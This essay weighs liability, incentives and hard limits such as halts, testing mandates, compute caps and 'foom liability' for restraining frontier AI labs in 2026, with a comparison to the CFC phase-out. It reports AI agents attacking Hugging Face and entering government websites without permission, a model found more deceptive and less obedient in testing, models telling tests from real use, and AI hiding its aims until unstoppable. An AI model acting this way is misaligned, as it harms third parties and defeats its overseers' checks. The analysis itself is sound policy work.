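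The delay's cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI had to announce it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept most of its work. It published GPT-6.2's system card on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after an October launch would have happened. At the $20 billion a year that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, it would have taken in about $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion in that time. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5%, the delay cost roughly $45 million to $130 million in sales. OpenAI's revenue had probably grown by then, which would make the loss larger, but it was still modest for a company worth more than $850 billion.

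Customers could have been the reason, because both faults would have hurt the businesses that use Codex. But they had not used the model, so OpenAI would have been acting on complaints it only expected. The users who threatened to leave were objecting to the delay, not to the faults. If OpenAI was listening mainly to customers, it had reasons both for and against the delay.

No regulator ordered the decision, but the law may still have mattered, because OpenAI was already in trouble over the attack on Hugging Face. If it had released a model that its own tests had found more deceptive and less obedient, and an agent had then broken into another company, those test results would have been strong evidence of negligence. The company was under political pressure too. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had recently disclosed that its agents had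 entered government websites without permission, and that its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and would have looked foolish if he had then released this model.

OpenAI says the model failed its internal standards, and its earlier behaviour supports this. On August 7 it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Later that month it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A week before shelving GPT-6.1, it paused training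 of its most advanced models. On the day the news came out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier training run before continuing it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking abilities as the two reasons for the company's stricter safeguards. Most likely, the failed tests stopped the release, and the summer's accidents, with the lawsuits and political attention they brought, had made OpenAI more willing to act on such results. Some people suspected that stopping the release was a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

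Jackson thinks the decision was right but that no private company should make it, since a rival could respond to OpenAI's caution by releasing its own model sooner. OpenAI has promised to develop shared standards with other labs "with or without government support", which might make rivals less tempted to do that if the others agree. OpenAI also had a replacement ready within weeks. It would have faced a much harder choice if GPT-6.1 had been its only new model for a year and a rival had just overtaken it.

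## The argument that only hard limits work

OpenAI lost fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1. People who want hard limits expect a lab to behave differently when caution would mean losing the lead. Some of them think no lawsuit, premium or prize could be large enough to change that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most uncompromising case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same performance. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would almost certainly want something its makers had not intended, and that people would lose any struggle with it. They argue that engineers could not learn from this failure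 as they normally do, because nobody would survive it. They therefore want a worldwide treaty against developing superintelligence. The treaty would forbid anyone to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and governments would, as a last resort, bomb a data centre that violated it.

This argument depends largely on whether lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks they do, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, labs can learn from mistakes that people survive, and commercial incentives can reward them for learning. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a lab could fix every fault it found in weaker models and still fail with the first model whose failure people would not survive.

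In October 2025, a much larger group signed a statement with a milder demand. It asks governments to ban work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, counts 71,390 signatures. Five Nobel laureates signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports a poll in which 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo. The statement's organisers commissioned the poll, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

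### Nobody can sue after an extinction

Damages cannot deter a disaster that would leave no one alive to sue, hear the case or pay. The usual reply is that smaller accidents will come first and courts can award heavy damages for them, as Weil proposes.

A lab executive who believed that a training run had a 5% chance of killing everyone would have a strong reason to stop it even without the threat of a lawsuit, because the executive would die too. An executive who wrongly thinks the chance is negligible is more worrying. Damages for medium-sized accidents do influence that person, who can fear a $10 billion bill without believing that AI could cause extinction.

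This reply fails if no smaller accident comes first. An AI that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would have no record of accidents, so its developer would have paid nothing by then. Self-preservation also does little to restrain executives who expect a rival to build the same system anyway.

### A race rewards the lab that skips precautions

Suppose two labs can each spend three months on precautions before a release. If both do, each loses $1 billion in sales. If only one does, it loses $6 billion and its rival gains $5 billion. Each lab that takes the precautions also reduces the danger to both labs, which is worth $1.5 billion to each of them.

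If both labs take the precautions, each gains $2 billion. If only one takes them, it loses $4.5 billion and its rival gains $6.5 billion. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the precautions whatever the other does, so both skip them and neither gains anything.

A penalty of more than $4.5 billion for skipping the precautions would reverse that choice. The government could impose it as a fine or a tax, or by withdrawing a licence. A large enough penalty could therefore restrain every lab, just as a halt would. But a halt is easier to check. An inspector can probably tell whether a data centre is training a very large model, but may be unable to tell whether three months of safety work achieved anything.

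### Courts are slower than AI

Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI took about 15 months to settle. AI models can change a great deal in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluator METR, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The length of task that a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months.

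Fifteen months is about 4.2 doublings, an 18-fold increase. The best public models in November 2026 could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, a family that sued over such a model would settle when the best models could manage about 485 hours, or 12 working weeks. The settlement would concern a product that nobody still used, although a model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily proportionally more dangerous.

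Rules can be just as slow. The table applies the same doubling rate to other legal processes, including the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Process | Time taken | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| California suspends Cruise's permit after the crash | 22 days | 0.2 |
| California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | about 4 months | 1.1 |
| Garcia's suit, from filing to settlement | about 15 months | 4.2 |
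| Montreal Protocol, from signing to taking effect | 15.5 months | 4.3 |
| Airbag law of 1991, from passage to deadline | almost 6 years | 19 |

Officials act fastest when they already have the power to act. In June 2026 the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because there was no AI safety law, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Wanting officials to act quickly is therefore a reason to give a regulator standing powers now, before anyone knows exactly what they will be needed for.

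Lawsuits can also change a company's behaviour long before they end. Character.AI restricted its model for teenagers less than two months after Garcia sued. But a lab deciding how careful to be must guess what a court will award for harm caused by a kind of model that no court has yet considered, and it may guess too low.

### Models that nobody sells

Customers, insurers and government buyers deal with products. A lab can use a model for months before selling it, and one of the model's most dangerous uses may be to build the next one.

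In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Research done by AI probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

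Liability covers a model in testing if it harms an outsider, as OpenAI discovered after the attack on Hugging Face. But research that goes to plan has no victim, and customers have no reason to object to it, because it gives them better models sooner. This argument is harder to answer than the other four. It also counts against rules that apply only at a model's release, which would miss the same research, so a limit would have to cover training and internal use.

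### Companies can lobby against incentives

Labs have tried to limit their liability, and any incentive expensive enough to matter gives them a reason to try harder. But this is a weak argument for a halt, because labs would have even more reason to fight one. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026. If a halt destroyed a tenth of that value, its investors would lose about $140 billion, far more than any lab expects to pay in damages.

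A ban does have one political advantage, because voters can easily see when legislators weaken it. A bill to let labs resume building superintelligence would be front-page news, while a clause that changes the liability standard from carelessness to recklessness could save a lab billions of dollars with few people noticing.

### The call to slow down

The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of how much restraint labs would show when no law required it and nobody was openly paying for it. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly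 reduce the risk.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's concerns the same day, and Altman said he would not take OpenAI public before 2027 (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman also promised to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the general direction, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella was more reserved (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

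Governments were much less interested. Trump called the fears "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of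 accelerating ambition*). These controls are useful if the companies apply them, but the accord did not commit anyone to slow down.

Anthropic went further on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to work such as alignment (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

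Forecasters who support a much longer slowdown estimated what such measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
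| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | about a year for AI's rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

The first two estimates come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, which also published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The estimates therefore don't confirm one another, and all of them depend on guesses about how AI will speed up research.

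The small effects have a plausible explanation, though. While Anthropic postpones one training run, its researchers keep working with models that are only slightly worse, and the next run benefits from what they learn. But Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. A delay of 2 to 3 days in capabilities doesn't measure how well the six weeks served those purposes, and no outsider has published a measurement.

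The delay may have been expensive. At Anthropic's April revenue of $30 billion a year, a model that raised sales by a fifth would bring in $6 billion a year, so a six-week delay would cost about $700 million. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8% early on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

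Companies did restrain themselves somewhat, contrary to a strict version of the race argument. Their motives were partly commercial. Sacks accused them of fearing "massive product-liability exposure", and Anthropic attracts staff by being careful. But each company chose measures it found acceptable and could drop them at any time. White notes that Anthropic had also decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Amodei had hoped for at least an extra year, but even by Gould and Bostock's estimate, the 14-day wait would provide only about a tenth of a year.

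Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants the driver to stop. Häggström first thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but revised the 50 to 85 after the second essay.

### The case against a halt

Amodei opposes stopping AI development because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and safe AI is possible. He estimates that American labs are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, the United States would lose its lead within about a year if it stopped alone.

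Lifland accepts that a safe slowdown would take many years and need China's agreement. He would pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. Governments could check compliance partly by tracking advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. But as training methods improve, a given level of capability requires fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres. China's public rejection may not be final, since its minister of state security has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

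A halt could delay very large benefits. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and a five-year halt postponed this entirely. Fifty million more people would die, about 0.6% of the world's population. The halt would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. Many researchers put the risk of extinction well above 0.6%, but the calculation depends on how much a halt would reduce that risk. A halt that only careful labs obeyed might increase it. A ban on superintelligence would not postpone every benefit, because people could still use existing models and build specialised medical ones.

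Critics also suspect that the leading labs want rules to keep out competitors. Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", and when Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted similar accusations. The charge is more convincing against expensive tests, which a large lab can afford but a start-up may not be able to. A halt at the frontier would restrict the leaders most, because their rivals could keep improving until they reached the same limit.

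A halt might also end with a jump in AI capabilities. If governments stopped large training runs for two years while the world's AI computing power doubled each year, the first run after the halt could be four times as large as the last one before it. Researchers would also have two years of untested ideas. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages and by restricting research as well as training, but they would have to resist pressure to lift all the restrictions at once.

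### The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

Governments have successfully banned a profitable product worldwide at least once. The product was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Lawsuits could have done little to prevent this, because nobody with skin cancer could prove which company's gas had caused it.

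DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it publicly promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It also researched substitutes and found some, but expected them to cost several times as much. Customers had no reason to pay extra for a refrigerator that protected everyone else. Around 1980, when further American regulation began to look less likely, DuPont largely stopped this research.

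Sprays were an exception, because manufacturers already had cheap alternatives to CFCs and customer pressure was enough to make some of them switch. American consumers turned away from CFC sprays in the mid-1970s, and some companies dropped them before the United States banned most of them in 1978.

British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, with new rules expected, DuPont restarted its research and supported an international limit. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed that rich countries would halve their production of CFCs by the end of the century. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still rejected calls from three senators to stop making them. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments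 later set a 1996 deadline for rich countries to do the same.

The limit on CFCs made substitutes profitable by removing the cheaper product. Suppose a CFC costs $1 a kilogram and a substitute costs $4. No refrigerator maker buys the substitute while both are available, because its rivals would undercut it. Once the law sets a date after which nobody may use the CFC, every refrigerator maker needs the substitute, and a chemical company can build a factory knowing it will have customers. DuPont was well placed to supply them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the prospect of these sales helps explain why the company came to support regulation.

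New evidence about ozone is the main alternative explanation, and it probably determined the timing of the 1988 announcement. But DuPont searched for substitutes when it expected rules, and it cut that research around 1980, when it no longer expected them, even though scientists had not withdrawn their warning. This suggests that the expected rules mattered a great deal.

The treaty also encouraged countries to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 rich countries helped poorer ones pay to phase out the chemicals. Cheating could be detected. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

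The limits on CFCs are good evidence that a hard limit can create a commercial incentive instead of replacing one, but CFCs were an easier case than AI. They brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chemists could also test whether a substitute destroyed ozone, and a deadline for safe AI would create a similar market only if someone could tell which models were safe. Even with CFCs, companies did only what the rule required. Many of the new chemicals did not harm the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed to limit them in 2016.

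### Tests, caps and foom liability

Several proposals would impose a hard limit without stopping development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. In November he proposed extending this power to training and to models used only inside a lab.

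If the government can block a model's release, labs profit from getting approval quickly. A model that would earn $6 billion a year loses about $16 million in sales for each day it waits, so approval a month sooner would be worth almost $500 million. The lab could spend that money on better safety work or on training the model to pass. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Officials could also abuse the power to block releases, as Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. Lifland expects many contested decisions but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own risks.

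Larsen and Dean would have the law cap the share of a lab's computing power that goes to capabilities research, which is easier to measure. Labs would disclose how they used their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. In their illustration, a lab cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The lab could recover some of the cost of the cap by selling the additional computing power, if customers wanted the extra service and its rivals also obeyed the cap. Larsen and Dean doubt that the extra year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. An auditor would also have to decide what counted as capabilities research, and a lab would have a strong incentive to classify that research as something else.

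Robin Hanson, an economist, has proposed a price instead. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to control, and under his "foom liability" a developer would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ,

where *H* is the harm, *M* is a fixed minimum and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. They are that the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, had negligent monitoring, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

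Suppose an AI does $2 million of damage, the minimum is $8 million and the multiplier is 5. The developer owes $10 million if the AI had none of the warning signs, and $6.25 billion if it had four. Better monitoring would remove one sign and cut the bill to $1.25 billion, so a lab would profit from removing the features that worry people most. A jury would only need to count the signs, whereas under Weil's proposal it would have to estimate the chance of a disaster. But the formula applies only after somebody suffers harm, and damages hundreds of times larger than the harm would face the same constitutional obstacle as Weil's proposal.

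Critics object that foom liability amounts to a ban, particularly if labs also had to insure against it. Insurers may all refuse to cover a bill that multiplies by five with each warning sign, and a lab that could not buy cover would have to stop development. Liability has stopped production in another industry. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aeroplanes in 1986, blaming the cost of lawsuits, and resumed only after Congress limited suits over old aircraft in 1994.

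Supporters of incentives reply that an insurer can change its mind as it learns more, and can cover a well-monitored lab while refusing a reckless one, which a general ban cannot do. The amount a developer owes depends heavily on the multiplier. If it were 2 instead of 5, the developer with four warning signs would owe $160 million, which a frontier lab could easily pay. Nobody has a good way to choose between those numbers, so legislators could accidentally set the multiplier high enough to close the industry, or too low to make any difference.
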